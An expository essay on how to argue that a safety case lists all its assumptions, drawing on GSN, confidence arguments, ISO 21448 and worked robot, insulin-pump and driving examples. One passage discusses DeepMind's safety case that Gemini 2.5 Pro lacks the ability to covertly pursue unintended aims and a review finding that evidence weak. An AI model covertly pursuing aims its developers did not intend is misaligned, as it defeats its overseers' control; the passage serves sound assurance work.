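# Arguing that a safety case lists all its assumptions

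## What a safety case assumes and what a complete list would be

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The nuclear, railway and medical industries have long relied on safety cases, and car makers now write them for automated driving. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" when the argument may concern another property, such as security. Both kinds of case rest on context assumptions, which are things the author takes as true about the system's surroundings and use. If one of these assumptions is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion. An auditor can check each listed assumption, but it is much harder to tell whether any are missing.

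Early safety engineers investigated accidents and prescribed methods to prevent a repeat, as Rushby (2015) recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. This works for building codes but less well for novel systems, which go wrong in novel ways, so engineers came to argue explicitly about each particular system. A complete argument would have to cover every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could fail. Both are potentially infinite and the resources for exploring them are finite, so Rushby grants that assurance can give no absolute guarantee.

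### Claims, evidence and assumptions

In Rushby's account, an assurance case has a claim that states the property to be assured, evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is enough to support the claim. Each step of the argument supports one claim with evidence or smaller claims. Most steps are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it.

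Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, maintains the definition, and the current version is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) includes a small diagram that shows most of the symbols. The rectangle at the top contains a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. This goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. A line with a solid arrowhead leads down to a parallelogram containing the strategy, which explains how the claims below support the claim above. In this case, the strategy is to argue over all hazards. Two more rectangles below it contain the claims that the design mitigates hazard 1 and that it mitigates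 hazard 2. A circle under the first of these, called a "solution", refers to the evidence. The things the argument takes for granted are off to the side, connected by lines with hollow arrowheads. One is a context element, the hazard list. The other is an oval marked with the letter A, for assumption, and it contains the words "All hazards are completely and correctly identified".

SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and an assumption attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument below it. So everything in this diagram depends on the claim that no hazard is missing from the list, which is the only claim given no support. SCSC's own introductory example has the same structure. To address this, Hawkins and colleagues propose a separate confidence argument, linked to the diagram at marks they call assurance claim points.

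Rushby doubts that assumptions differ much from other subclaims, since a claim depends on all of them being true. He also finds the meaning of GSN's context elements poorly defined. A condition the argument depends on may appear in an assumption oval, a context box or the wording of a claim, so a reviewer who collects only the ovals will miss some conditions.

### The infrared detector

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier claims that the report is always correct, provided some assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions concern the component's inputs, and the supplier of another component can guarantee them in its own safety case. Others are about things that no component controls. If the component uses an infrared camera,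 the worker must have a certain body temperature, and the camera must be able to detect it through the worker's clothing. The supplier may therefore have to restrict what workers wear.

A robot manufacturer might mount the detector on a factory robot that stops when the camera detects a worker in its path. The clothing assumption then passes from the camera supplier's safety case to the robot manufacturer's, and finally to the company that runs the factory, the only one of the three that can issue overalls to the workers.

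The manufacturer can check whether the assumption is true by putting the permitted overalls on people and pointing the camera at them. It could still become false later, for example if the factory buys thicker jackets next winter. Even if it stays true, the robot may hit somebody because the argument also depended on something that nobody wrote down.

Accident history includes assumptions that were false from the start and assumptions that became false later. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, whose designers relied on redundant units failing independently even though the units shared a failure mode. Engineers had disproved the independence of the space shuttle Challenger's O-ring seals years before the fatal flight, but nobody recorded the change in the database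 used for the launch decision. Leveson's example of an assumption that becomes false is an air traffic control system whose airspace grows more crowded than its designers considered. Leveson proposes a monitoring programme to catch both kinds of error. Leveson also sets a separate goal of completeness, which is that the process identify all critical assumptions, but concedes that no process is perfect.

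### What completeness means

Let $S$ be the set of situations that can arise in the stated use and environment, let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be the listed assumptions, and let $C$ be the safety claim. The list is complete if

$$\text{there is no } s \in S \text{ such that } A_1(s), \dots, A_n(s) \text{ all hold and } C(s) \text{ fails.}$$

For the robot, let $C$ be the claim that it stops before it reaches the worker. Suppose the list has two assumptions, that the camera is in working order and that body heat shows through the clothing. An infrared camera detects a person by contrast with the background. A worker in permitted overalls walks past an oven wall that is as warm as the surface of the overalls. Both assumptions hold, but the worker doesn't show up in the image and the robot doesn't stop. This one situation proves that the list is incomplete. The missing assumption is that the background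 is cooler or warmer than the worker by some margin.

The definition does not require a list to include facts that have no bearing on $C$, so leaving out the colour of the worker's boots does no harm. Completeness also does not depend on whether the listed assumptions are true, so checking them more carefully does not make the list more complete.

It is also easy to make a list complete if its entries are vague enough. Adler and Klaes's assumption requires body temperature to be detectable despite clothes "or other circumstances". That last phrase covers the oven wall, but it also covers everything else, so nobody can check the assumption. A useful list has to be both complete and specific enough for somebody in the factory to verify.

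Completeness depends on $S$, and for automated vehicles $S$ is usually fixed by the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work safely. In its standard ISO 21448, the international standards body ISO (2022) notes that these conditions can be spatial, temporal, intrinsic to the system or environmental. A narrow domain shrinks $S$ and makes completeness easier to reach, since a fenced hall holds fewer surprises than a street. But a domain is a description, and an entry such as "indoor hall, dry floor, daytime shifts" allows the oven wall without listing it. Staying inside the domain is also an assumption, and ISO counts it as misuse when a driver switches the system on outside it.

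Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difficulty of leaving $S$ vague. The developers claim that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims they did not intend, and they support this with tests on proxy tasks. Inferring safety from these tests requires the context assumption that the model in use will resemble the model tested. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged the results to be moderate evidence of limited ability on the test tasks and only weak evidence of inability in deployment. The reviewers also could not establish what deployment meant. The case covers "internal deployment" but does not specify which teams would use the model and for what, whether it would have tools or long-term memory, or whether the term included all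 of Google and its roughly 185,000 employees. Until someone settles these details, there is no definite answer to whether the assumptions are complete.

A safety case can at least state its boundary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what is inside the assured system, what is part of its environment, what is out of scope and how the system can change during the period the claim covers. In its worked example, a company called RobotCorp assures its configured AI agent and lists what it relies on but does not assure: the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, the law and the person who makes the decision.

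### Why assumptions go missing

A light barrier that shuts a machine down when something crosses the beam needs few assumptions, but it stops the machine more often than necessary. Designers who want safety without losing performance build functions that respond to the situation, for example by slowing a robot arm only when a person is close or steering around an obstacle instead of braking. Adler and Klaes raise two problems with such functions.

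One difficulty is the number of implicit context assumptions. To swerve around a worker, a robot has to predict the worker's speed and direction and allow for objects that block the camera's view. Each calculation and each sensor limit adds assumptions, and engineers have to identify them all and ensure that they hold. The factory robot that stops has to detect that somebody is there, but one that swerves also depends on the worker keeping about the same pace and on nobody else standing in the new path.

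The other problem is the open context. Engineers who do not know the place of operation, or cannot constrain it, can hardly foresee every relevant condition. The function may then meet its specification and still be unsafe in some edge case. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot in an open work yard with bicyclists and many other moving objects. If the engineers are unaware of one type of object, the robot's evasive manoeuvres may be wrong for it.

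In practice the two problems occur together. A limit on obstacle speed in the steering software is an implicit assumption that a careful reader of the code could find. It does no harm until a bicycle exceeds the limit, and reading the code won't reveal that there are bicycles in the yard.

Following a standard also does not show that the list of assumptions is complete. An auditor can confirm that a manufacturer applied the techniques the standard requires for finding context assumptions, but the argument that those techniques find all of them remains implicit. Adler and Klaes warn that this argument may rest on an outdated assumption, namely that safety functions are fairly simple and do not react to the details of a complex environment.

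### Completeness relative to a model

Engineers can often prove a weaker claim, that a list is complete given a particular classification. Rushby describes an argument that part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The list of cases is complete given those three modes, but the argument works only if there are no others, which has to be shown separately.

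This is relative completeness, which means that no situation *that the model can describe* satisfies all the assumptions and violates the claim. Suppose the robot's engineers distinguish three kinds of clothing, four distances and two lighting conditions. They can test all 24 combinations, add an assumption wherever the camera fails, and truthfully report that they have examined every combination. But wall temperature is not one of their variables, so the worker at the oven falls into the same combination as workers whom the camera sees well. To show that the list is complete, and not just relatively complete, the engineers must also claim that their model distinguishes everything that matters to safety. That claim is itself an assumption, and it often goes unlisted.

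### The four areas of ISO 21448

Car makers have a standard vocabulary for what the model leaves out. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from gaps in the specification or limits of the technology, without any fault in hardware or software. A "triggering condition" in the surroundings turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour, as when an emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its division of scenarios into four areas works equally well for the factory robot. The examples in the table are invented.

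| Area | Known to the engineers? | Hazardous? | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A worker in permitted overalls crosses, and the robot stops |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | A worker crosses in an insulated cold-store jacket that hides body heat |
| 3 | No | Yes | A worker crosses in front of an oven wall as warm as the overalls |
| 4 | No | No | A crate of warm castings stands in the path, and the robot stops needlessly |

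The engineers could not have written the last two rows, since writing them down would make the scenarios known. Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and remedying it moves it to area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this sequence for a simulated navigation system. The simulator flags a layout in which the system breaches its safety boundaries, and engineers record the layout as known and hazardous, then develop a mitigation. The remedy for the oven wall might be a second sensor, or a new entry on the list of assumptions that keeps the robot away from ovens without changing its design.

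The unknown hazardous scenarios in Area 3 only partly overlap with the gaps in a list of assumptions. If every listed assumption holds in such a scenario, the list is incomplete. A scenario that involves a forbidden jacket doesn't reveal a gap, because it violates an assumption already on the list.

Nobody can show that area 3 is empty, and ISO does not ask for that. The manufacturer must demonstrate, with sufficient confidence, that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, according to the summary in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024). The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, but risk also depends on how probable each scenario is and how severe the harm would be, so a thousand unknown scenarios may pose less risk than a single one that is more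 probable or more harmful.

Applied to assumptions, this gives the notion of sufficient completeness. A list is sufficiently complete if the situations that its missing assumptions would have excluded add too little risk to overturn the claim that the system is *acceptably* safe. To use invented numbers, if the factory tolerates one missed worker in 10 million crossings and the oven wall causes one in 50 million, the list is incomplete but this gap uses only a fifth of the allowance. A second gap that causes one miss in 8 million crossings exceeds the allowance by itself. The engineers can make this calculation only for gaps they have found.

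For the others they need some estimate of what they have not seen, and the standard helps less with this. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk but finds no metric for the number and probability of the hazardous scenarios. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448.) *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) questions the standard's assumption that developers can reach "complete-enough" specifications before deployment. But the standard also requires manufacturers to define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that a newly discovered hazard, or a changed assumption about the environment or traffic rules, may require the manufacturer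 to reconsider the risk evaluation after release.

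## How a confidence argument for completeness is built

Hawkins and colleagues propose a confidence argument that gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. They devised it for safety cases in general, but an author can use the same method to argue that a list of assumptions is complete.

### Why safety and confidence are separate

Suppose a manufacturer has tested its robot's brakes and wants to add that the test engineers were well qualified. The test is evidence that the robot stops, while the engineers' qualifications are only a reason to trust the test. Most safety cases put both kinds of material into one argument. According to Hawkins and colleagues, authors then include anything that might bear on safety, and the argument grows so large that necessary parts go missing and nobody notices the weak ones. They cite the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft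 in Afghanistan in 2006, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes the review's finding that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers".

Under their rule, the safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must have a direct role in the causal chain that leads to a hazard. Statements about the quality of tests, documents and staff go into the confidence argument. Each part of the confidence argument must justify a particular assertion in the safety argument, so general reassurance does not belong there. The company's forty years of experience would probably not qualify for either argument. Hawkins and colleagues report that their first trials made safety arguments shorter and clearer, though they give no figures.

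### Inference, context and solution

An assurance claim point is a small black square on a line in the diagram. On a line between a claim and the claims below it, the square marks an asserted inference, such as the assertion that a system is acceptably safe if the design mitigates every listed hazard. On a line to an item of evidence, it marks an asserted solution, such as the assertion that stress tests show a component can withstand the specified forces. On a line to a context element or an assumption, it marks an asserted context, meaning that the item is the right one for that place in the argument.

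A missing assumption has no symbol in the diagram, so it has no line on which to put a claim point. The author can instead make the whole list of assumptions a context element and put the claim point on that element's line. The author can also argue completeness at each inference, by arguing that the lower claims and the listed assumptions together are enough for the claim above. Arguing at each inference shows which step a missing assumption would undermine, but a single claim about the list is easier to maintain and to assign to somebody.

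The author has to argue that each item of context, such as a hazard list, is both trustworthy and appropriate. Trustworthy means free of flaws, which engineers usually judge by the process that produced the item. Appropriate means suited to this system, application and setting. A hazard list carefully drawn up for a hall without ovens is trustworthy, but it is not appropriate for a hall that has them. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the integrity of evidence is generally easier to argue than its appropriateness.

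Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, later criticised this part of it in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014). He objects that neither "trustworthy" nor "appropriate" has a testable definition. This use of context also conflicts with the rules of Goal Structuring Notation, which forbid using context elements for information that supports a claim's validity. An author who attaches a hazard list adds the unstated premise that the list has every property the argument below it needs. Someone who reads only the safety argument sees a box labelled "List of credible hazards" and no claim that the list is complete. This is a good reason to write out the completeness claim.

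Completeness differs from most other matters in a confidence argument because leaving out an important assumption makes the reasoning itself invalid. If the test engineers are unqualified, by contrast, there is less reason to believe that the brakes work, but the reasoning from working brakes to a safe robot is unaffected.

### What to show at a claim point

At each claim point, the author has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining assurance deficits (gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence), and that these deficits are too small to cause concern. The author breaks the grounds into smaller claims until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document or result supports the assertion.

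Deficits are harder to assess, because the missing evidence might support the claim or undermine it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a program that is supposed to always return a value, but whose control flow nobody has analysed to rule out infinite loops. They test for counter-evidence by estimating how likely such an analysis would be to find a loop. They also test sensitivity, which is how much the deficit would weaken the rest of the safety argument. For instance, an undiscovered loop does less damage if an independent timer restarts the program whenever it hangs.

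The paper's text calls for both tests, but its diagram of the pattern requires only one to succeed. This matters for lists of assumptions because engineers can estimate the chance of counter-evidence only for a gap they can describe, such as never having tried the camera in steam, but they can assess sensitivity without describing the gap. For example, a bumper that stops the robot on contact would limit the harm from anything the camera misses, including a person it misses for a reason nobody has thought of.

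### The insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument covers five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction to the pump's materials. One of the claim points is that the list of credible hazards is complete and correct. They note that an omitted hazard might invalidate the safety claim, but they do not develop the argument for this point. They instead develop the argument that the design documents describe the pump accurately.

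The deficits considered are that the word processor may have corrupted the document, the safety case may cite the wrong version, and a patient may have altered the pump so that the document no longer matches it. On the test of counter-evidence, no users have reported that the word processor causes such faults. Sensitivity is low because engineers test and analyse the finished pump, which would expose an error in the document. There are also no reports of patients tampering with pumps, and the pump's internal checks would probably detect tampering and raise an alarm.

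These answers don't work for the hazard list. A new pump has no users yet, so the absence of reports means little. Testing reveals errors in a design document because engineers can compare the document with the pump, but they have nothing similar to compare the hazard list with. If they derive their tests from the list, they won't test for a hazard it omits.

Lower down, the authors divide insulin deliveries into those the patient commanded and those they did not. This division is logically complete, but it depends on how "commanded" is defined. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so the definition must specify whether a dose triggered by an attacker counts as commanded.

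In 2025 Hawkins returned to the pump and sketched the argument that the earlier paper had left out. At first the hazard log contains only low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers then look for challenges to their own case and learn that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, so they add that hazard. The confidence argument claims that the log is complete because the identification process was rigorous and clearly defined, qualified people followed it, and reviewers checked the result. A separate operational argument covers a system through which users can report new hazards.

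All the claims about the process could have been true of the first log, even though it lacked allergic reactions. The corrected log still lacks electric shock, which was on the 2011 list. The pump is a simplified teaching example, so this omission is no evidence of a dangerous product. Anyone who compares the two lists can see the gap in a minute, but more evidence about the staff's qualifications would not have revealed it. Evidence about the process supports trustworthiness well, but to argue for completeness, the author also needs some evidence from outside the process that produced the list.

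### A completeness argument for the infrared camera

The following argument for the factory robot is invented, as are all its numbers. After discovering the problem with the oven wall, the manufacturer lists five assumptions:

- $A_1$: the camera is in working order.
- $A_2$: body heat shows through the permitted overalls.
- $A_3$: the surface of the overalls is at least 4 °C warmer or cooler than the background.
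- $A_4$: nothing blocks the camera's view of the worker.
- $A_5$: the floor is dry enough for the robot to brake within its normal distance.

The list becomes a context element of the safety argument, with a claim point on its line. The factory tolerates one missed worker in 10 million crossings, so the claim is

$$P(C \mid A_1, \dots, A_5) \ge 1 - 10^{-7},$$

where $C$ means that the robot stops before it reaches the worker, and the probability is over crossings in this hall. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, use a formula of this kind for a car's pedestrian detector. They also name a claim point for the validity of the assumptions about where the car operates, but they leave its argument to the safety case of the whole vehicle.

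To argue for trustworthiness, the manufacturer shows that every assumption in the camera supplier's safety case either appears on the manufacturer's own list or was removed for a recorded reason. One deficit is that the manufacturer can read the supplier's assumptions but cannot check how the supplier arrived at them, because the supplier keeps its internal analysis secret.

Three grounds support the claim that the list is complete enough. First, the engineers traced the chain of events that ends in a stop and wrote down what each step requires. Heat leaves the overalls, crosses the air and stands out from the background, the camera registers it, the software recognises a person, and the robot brakes in the distance left. Second, a maintenance fitter, a shift worker and an outside camera specialist tried to describe a crossing in which all five assumptions hold and the robot fails to stop.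 Third, the manufacturer staged 2,000 crossings in the hall in March. The robot missed three workers, twice because pallets blocked the view and once because oil was on the lens, so a listed assumption was false each time.

The manufacturer then records what it still does not know. The bumper stops the robot on contact, but this prevents injury only at low speed.

| Deficit | Is counter-evidence likely? | How sensitive is the safety argument? | Decision |
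|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody staged a crossing through steam from the parts washer | Yes, droplets in the air weaken infrared radiation | Very, because the robot passes the washer at full speed | Not acceptable |
| Every worker in the trials walked upright | Yes, the software may not recognise a kneeling person | Not very, because workers kneel only beside machines, where the robot creeps | Acceptable, but cheap to test |
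| The supplier's analysis is secret | Probably not, since 40 factories use the camera and none has reported an unexplained miss | Moderately, because the bumper helps only at low speed | Acceptable for now |

The trials also took place only in March, and in July the whole hall may be as warm as the overalls. But assumption $A_3$ already covers this, so the doubt belongs at its claim point.

Burton and colleagues studied a real counterpart to the kneeling worker. They trained a neural network to detect pedestrians, then covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian in 383 street images from Munich. At ten places in the network that responded mainly to the lower body, the response rate fell from between 80 and 85 percent to between 5 and 25 percent. They point out that an ordinary test set, which gives an overall score, might not reveal this reliance on the lower body. They measured activity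 inside the network, so the drop doesn't show how many pedestrians it would miss. But it does suggest an assumption that a developer could easily leave off the list, namely that the camera can see people's legs.

The manufacturer's case is still weak. The manufacturer cannot accept the steam deficit, and 2,000 crossings are far too few to establish a rate of one in 10 million. The bumper covers some unknown gaps in the camera's performance, but only where the robot moves slowly. The bumper and camera also share an assumption, because oil on the floor lengthens the braking distance whichever one triggers the stop. Hawkins and colleagues recommend looking for such common deficits when combining the parts of a confidence argument.

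### A published argument for driving scenarios

Developers of automated vehicles test them on catalogues of scenarios, such as following another car or turning left at a junction. Passing every test proves little if the catalogue has gaps. *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) proposes a way to argue that there are no gaps that matter. The paper applies this method to a scenario concept, a scheme that divides traffic into defined categories of scenario.

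They distinguish completeness from coverage. A scenario concept is either sufficiently complete for a use or not, depending on whether it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. Coverage is the measurable extent to which a set of scenarios or values represents a defined domain. In the factory, completeness would depend on whether there is a category for kneeling workers, and coverage would depend on the range of distances in the trials. A manufacturer could sample the distances for upright workers thoroughly and still learn nothing about kneeling ones.

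The authors use Goal Structuring Notation to divide the goal "the concept is complete" into subgoals. For each step they state a counter-hypothesis, for example that some elementary traffic situation fits none of the categories, and look for evidence that confirms or refutes it. They also collect objections from groups such as regulators, simulation engineers and customers. This forces whoever writes the argument to look for failures. But a counter-hypothesis is much easier to confirm than to refute. In the example, one situation that fits no category confirms it, while a set of recordings without such a situation refutes it only for those recordings.

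Some of the evidence Glasmacher and colleagues use is knowledge-based, such as expert surveys and known limits of the system. For example, a radar cannot detect colour, so a catalogue for a radar function can leave out the colour of vehicles. Data-driven evidence comes from recorded traffic and simulation, and includes signs that new recordings no longer contain new kinds of scenario. Glasmacher and colleagues hold that identifying unforeseen scenarios requires external input as well as argument.

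Part of the argument was tested on the inD dataset, which contains drone recordings of 13,499 trajectories at four urban intersections in Germany. The test used rules to detect each "base scenario", an elementary relation between the vehicle under test and one other object. The rules had to describe each category positively, because a division into vehicles and non-vehicles would have assigned everything to a category, including things nobody had thought of. The rules found 59,253 base scenarios, and each second of the recordings contained at least one.

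This is good evidence that the categories have no gap at their own level of detail in those recordings. It cannot show much more, because recordings from four intersections contain no motorway merges, and the authors call the dataset far from complete for a realistic domain. The coarse classification also limits the evidence, because a second of recording counts as assigned if one base scenario fits it, whatever else is happening. The authors assumed a system that reacts only to the movement of road users, and they left out perception problems. A similar scheme for the factory would miss the worker at the oven wall.

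The authors also checked whether the parameters of their scenarios could reproduce the recorded movements. They found small deviations, and whether these matter can only be determined by simulations with a particular driving system. They expect to have to repeat the comparison as new types of road user appear.

### How uncertain the context is

Burton and Herd (2023) examine claim points for machine learning in more detail in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, using a four-level scale of uncertainty. Level 1 is randomness in the world itself. Level 2 is uncertainty about a probability, which engineers can express as an interval. Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence behind the probability is complete, and level 4 is doubt about whether anyone understands the situation's structure well enough to give a probability at all. Doubts about missing assumptions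 belong mostly to levels 3 and 4, where more measurements of the same kind help little.

In Burton and Herd's analysis, asserted context includes the assumptions about the environment and the quality of the sensor data. Flaws in these assumptions undermine every claim that the safety requirements are complete, and confidence in the assumptions depends on evidence from the wider system. For a pedestrian detector, developers can define the possible inputs only qualitatively, partly because they do not fully understand what makes something a pedestrian. Burton and Herd rate the resulting uncertainty as severe, and possibly as outright ignorance, at level 4.

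Their second case is a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. A complete list of assumptions still matters for such a monitor, even though it reacts to unfamiliar inputs. Its developers assume that unfamiliar inputs will occur and will affect safety, and to check this they must first define which inputs are familiar. This brings back the uncertainty about what the system may encounter.

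Burton and Herd suggest restricting the environment, collecting observations while the system is in use, or simplifying the requirement so that the system detects all obstacles, human or not. Simplifying the requirement makes some assumptions unnecessary. For example, a factory robot that stops for any solid object needs no assumption about body heat, but it will also stop often for objects such as crates. The ratings on the scale are Burton and Herd's own judgements, so they are more useful for finding where there is doubt than for measuring how much there is.

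### The regress objection

The pattern by Hawkins and colleagues requires a safety case's author to show that they have found the assurance deficits at a claim point. Read strictly, this is another claim that a list is complete, so it needs its own grounds and its own list of deficits, and someone can then ask whether that list is complete. Burton and Herd describe the same problem for probabilities, where one can question the knowledge behind any estimate and then the confidence in that knowledge. They borrow the term "uncertainty escalator" for it. On this view, a confidence argument only moves the unsupported assumption to where fewer people will look.

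The usual reply is that a safety case needs sufficient confidence rather than certainty. Hawkins and colleagues ask authors to identify deficits as completely as practicable. They accept that nobody can normally remove every deficit, and let the author stop working on one once the effort spent reflects the risk it poses.

This is a good answer for deficits on the list, because engineers can weigh each of them. It is less convincing for unlisted deficits, because the author needs some limit on their combined effect to call them acceptable, and a longer list does not provide one. Suppose one team finds 20 deficits and resolves them all, while another finds five. The first team may have searched harder, or its system may have far more left to find.

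The author can escape the regress with evidence that does not depend on listing the gaps, such as the bumper or an estimate of how often entirely new situations still turn up. This evidence has assumptions too, such as that the bumper works or that the recordings are typical of the hall. But it is far easier to check that a bumper stops a slow robot than that a camera recognises people in all circumstances, so the doubt gets smaller from one level to the next. The objection therefore succeeds against a confidence argument made up entirely of lists and reviews of lists, but is much weaker where independent protection or measurement limits the effect of unlisted gaps.

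### Keeping two arguments together

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, agree that the safety and confidence arguments should be distinct, but object that claim points make it harder to see them together. They attach a "rationale" to each step of the safety argument and put the confidence claims for that step underneath it. Software can then show either argument alone or both at once. This helps with a completeness claim because a reader who reaches the list of assumptions also sees the reasons for believing that nothing is missing.

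They tried this on a draft safety case for an infusion pump from Kansas State University, which had more than 600 elements, 96 of them claims. Their review found 127 defeaters, or stated reasons to doubt some part of the case. The draft left out some evidence on purpose, so a finished case might have fewer defeaters. Still, a full confidence argument is a lot of work. Hawkins and colleagues expected this, and they allow people writing large cases to concentrate on the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. The completeness of the assumptions should be one of these, since so much of the case depends on it.

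The reviewer started with a checklist of five types of defeater but soon found that searching without it was more efficient. When the authors later sorted the defeaters, the groups resembled the three kinds of claim point. This was one review of one case, but it suggests that claim points are better for organising doubts than for finding them. Someone who only goes from one claim point to the next may therefore miss deficits. The authors also dealt with some defeaters by changing the safety argument, so the safety argument and the confidence argument have to develop together.

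### Whether auditors would agree

Even a well-built confidence argument ends in a judgement that the remaining deficits are acceptable. Adler and Klaes discussed this judgement with representatives of industry, accident insurers and standards bodies in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. They found no objective criteria that would ensure that different auditors reach the same verdict on the same case. A prescribed assessment procedure doesn't solve this problem, because it specifies how to assess a case but not when to accept it.

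Two competent auditors could disagree about the kneeling worker. One accepts the deficit because the bumper makes the argument less sensitive to it. The other rejects it because the camera will probably miss a kneeling person and the trial would take an afternoon. Both can cite Hawkins and colleagues, since one follows the pattern's diagram and the other follows the text.

Putting numbers on confidence would at least make such a disagreement visible. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) treat an assumption as a condition on the claim it supports. They express each opinion as shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one, and calculate how doubt spreads upwards through the argument. Their example adapts the small diagram by Hawkins and colleagues, in which the assumption is that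 all hazards have been found. When they lowered belief in that assumption, confidence in the top claim also fell.

Ordinary probabilities are enough to show the effect. Let $L$ mean that the list of assumptions is sufficiently complete and $G$ that the robot is acceptably safe. Then

$$P(G) = P(G \mid L)\,P(L) + P(G \mid \neg L)\,P(\neg L).$$

Suppose two auditors agree that $P(G \mid L) = 0.98$ and cautiously set $P(G \mid \neg L)$ to zero. If one puts $P(L)$ at 0.95 and the other at 0.6, their confidence in the robot's safety is about 0.93 and 0.59, respectively. The calculation shows that they disagree only about $P(L)$, but it gives neither a reason to revise that estimate.

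Adler and Klaes cite earlier research that found "no plausible justification" for basing decisions about critical systems on such techniques. Herd and colleagues concede that their own method still needs considerable expert involvement and that few practitioners have adopted quantitative assessment. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, point out that many methods of assessing confidence exist but little is known about their use in practice.

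Auditors may also disagree because they know different things. If a supplier hides the internal details of its safety case to protect trade secrets, people who might find a counterargument can't see them. An auditor of a system that uses machine learning needs to understand both safety engineering and data science, and Adler and Klaes say that people with a strong background in both are extremely rare. These concerns were raised in discussion, and the project did not measure how often auditors disagree.

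## Evidence from logic and models

Engineers can collect assumptions by asking people what might go wrong, or derive them by starting from the safety claim and working out what must be true for it to follow. Anyone who doubts a derived list can repeat the steps and see where each assumption came from, which is seldom possible with a list drawn up in a meeting.

### Deductive steps and missing premises

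Rushby would allow inductive reasoning only where evidence supports a claim. Where claims support a higher claim, the step should be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true as well. Take an inductive step in which the premises $p_1, \dots, p_n$ merely suggest the conclusion $c$. Unless the step is a plain fallacy, some further premise $a$ would make it deductive:

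$$a \land p_1 \land \dots \land p_n \Rightarrow c.$$

This $a$ is the missing assumption. Rushby thinks nobody can estimate how much doubt it represents, because anyone who knew enough about $a$ to estimate that doubt should have added $a$ to the argument.

Suppose the robot's manufacturer argues that the robot will stop before it reaches a worker, because the camera reports every worker within 3 metres and the robot brakes whenever the camera reports a worker. The conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises, because the robot may need more than 3 metres to stop. Adding the premise that the robot can stop within 3 metres isn't enough, because the worker may be walking towards it. Rushby recommends looking for such gaps by imagining a situation in which the claim is false and checking whether any premise rules it out.

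An author can also satisfy the rule trivially, because adding the premise "if $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are true, then so is $c$" makes any step deductive. It is the weakest premise that does so, and it is as uninformative as the phrase "or other circumstances" in the camera supplier's assumption. The rule therefore shows that something is missing, but somebody still has to work out what. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) suggests that while a safety case is under development, software could add a claim reading "something missing here" to every step that is not yet deductive. The claim has no evidence, so it serves as a reminder of the gap until the developers replace it.

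When a step in a safety argument covers each item in a list, such as a list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby require a "side claim" that the list is complete, supported by evidence such as a hazard analysis. The side claim is part of the safety argument, whereas Hawkins and colleagues put the completeness claim in a separate confidence argument. Rushby suspects that confidence claims attached to inductive steps are useless unless they are really missing assumptions, because no one can tell when an author has supplied enough of them. Both approaches need the same evidence that the list is complete, but the side claim has the advantage of being visible to someone who reads only the safety argument.

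Some philosophers would object that no finite list of premises is enough. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, but only if nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on indefinitely. Carl Hempel thought that such provisos raise a real problem for scientific laws, though other philosophers disagree. Rushby accepts that an unknown proviso could undermine any safety argument but still wants authors to write deductive steps. Authors who write "there may be other conditions" give reviewers nothing to attack, whereas by writing a deductive step they declare "this is where we make our stand". This is a good argument about how to get useful reviews, but writing a deductive step doesn't make the list any more likely to be complete before review begins.

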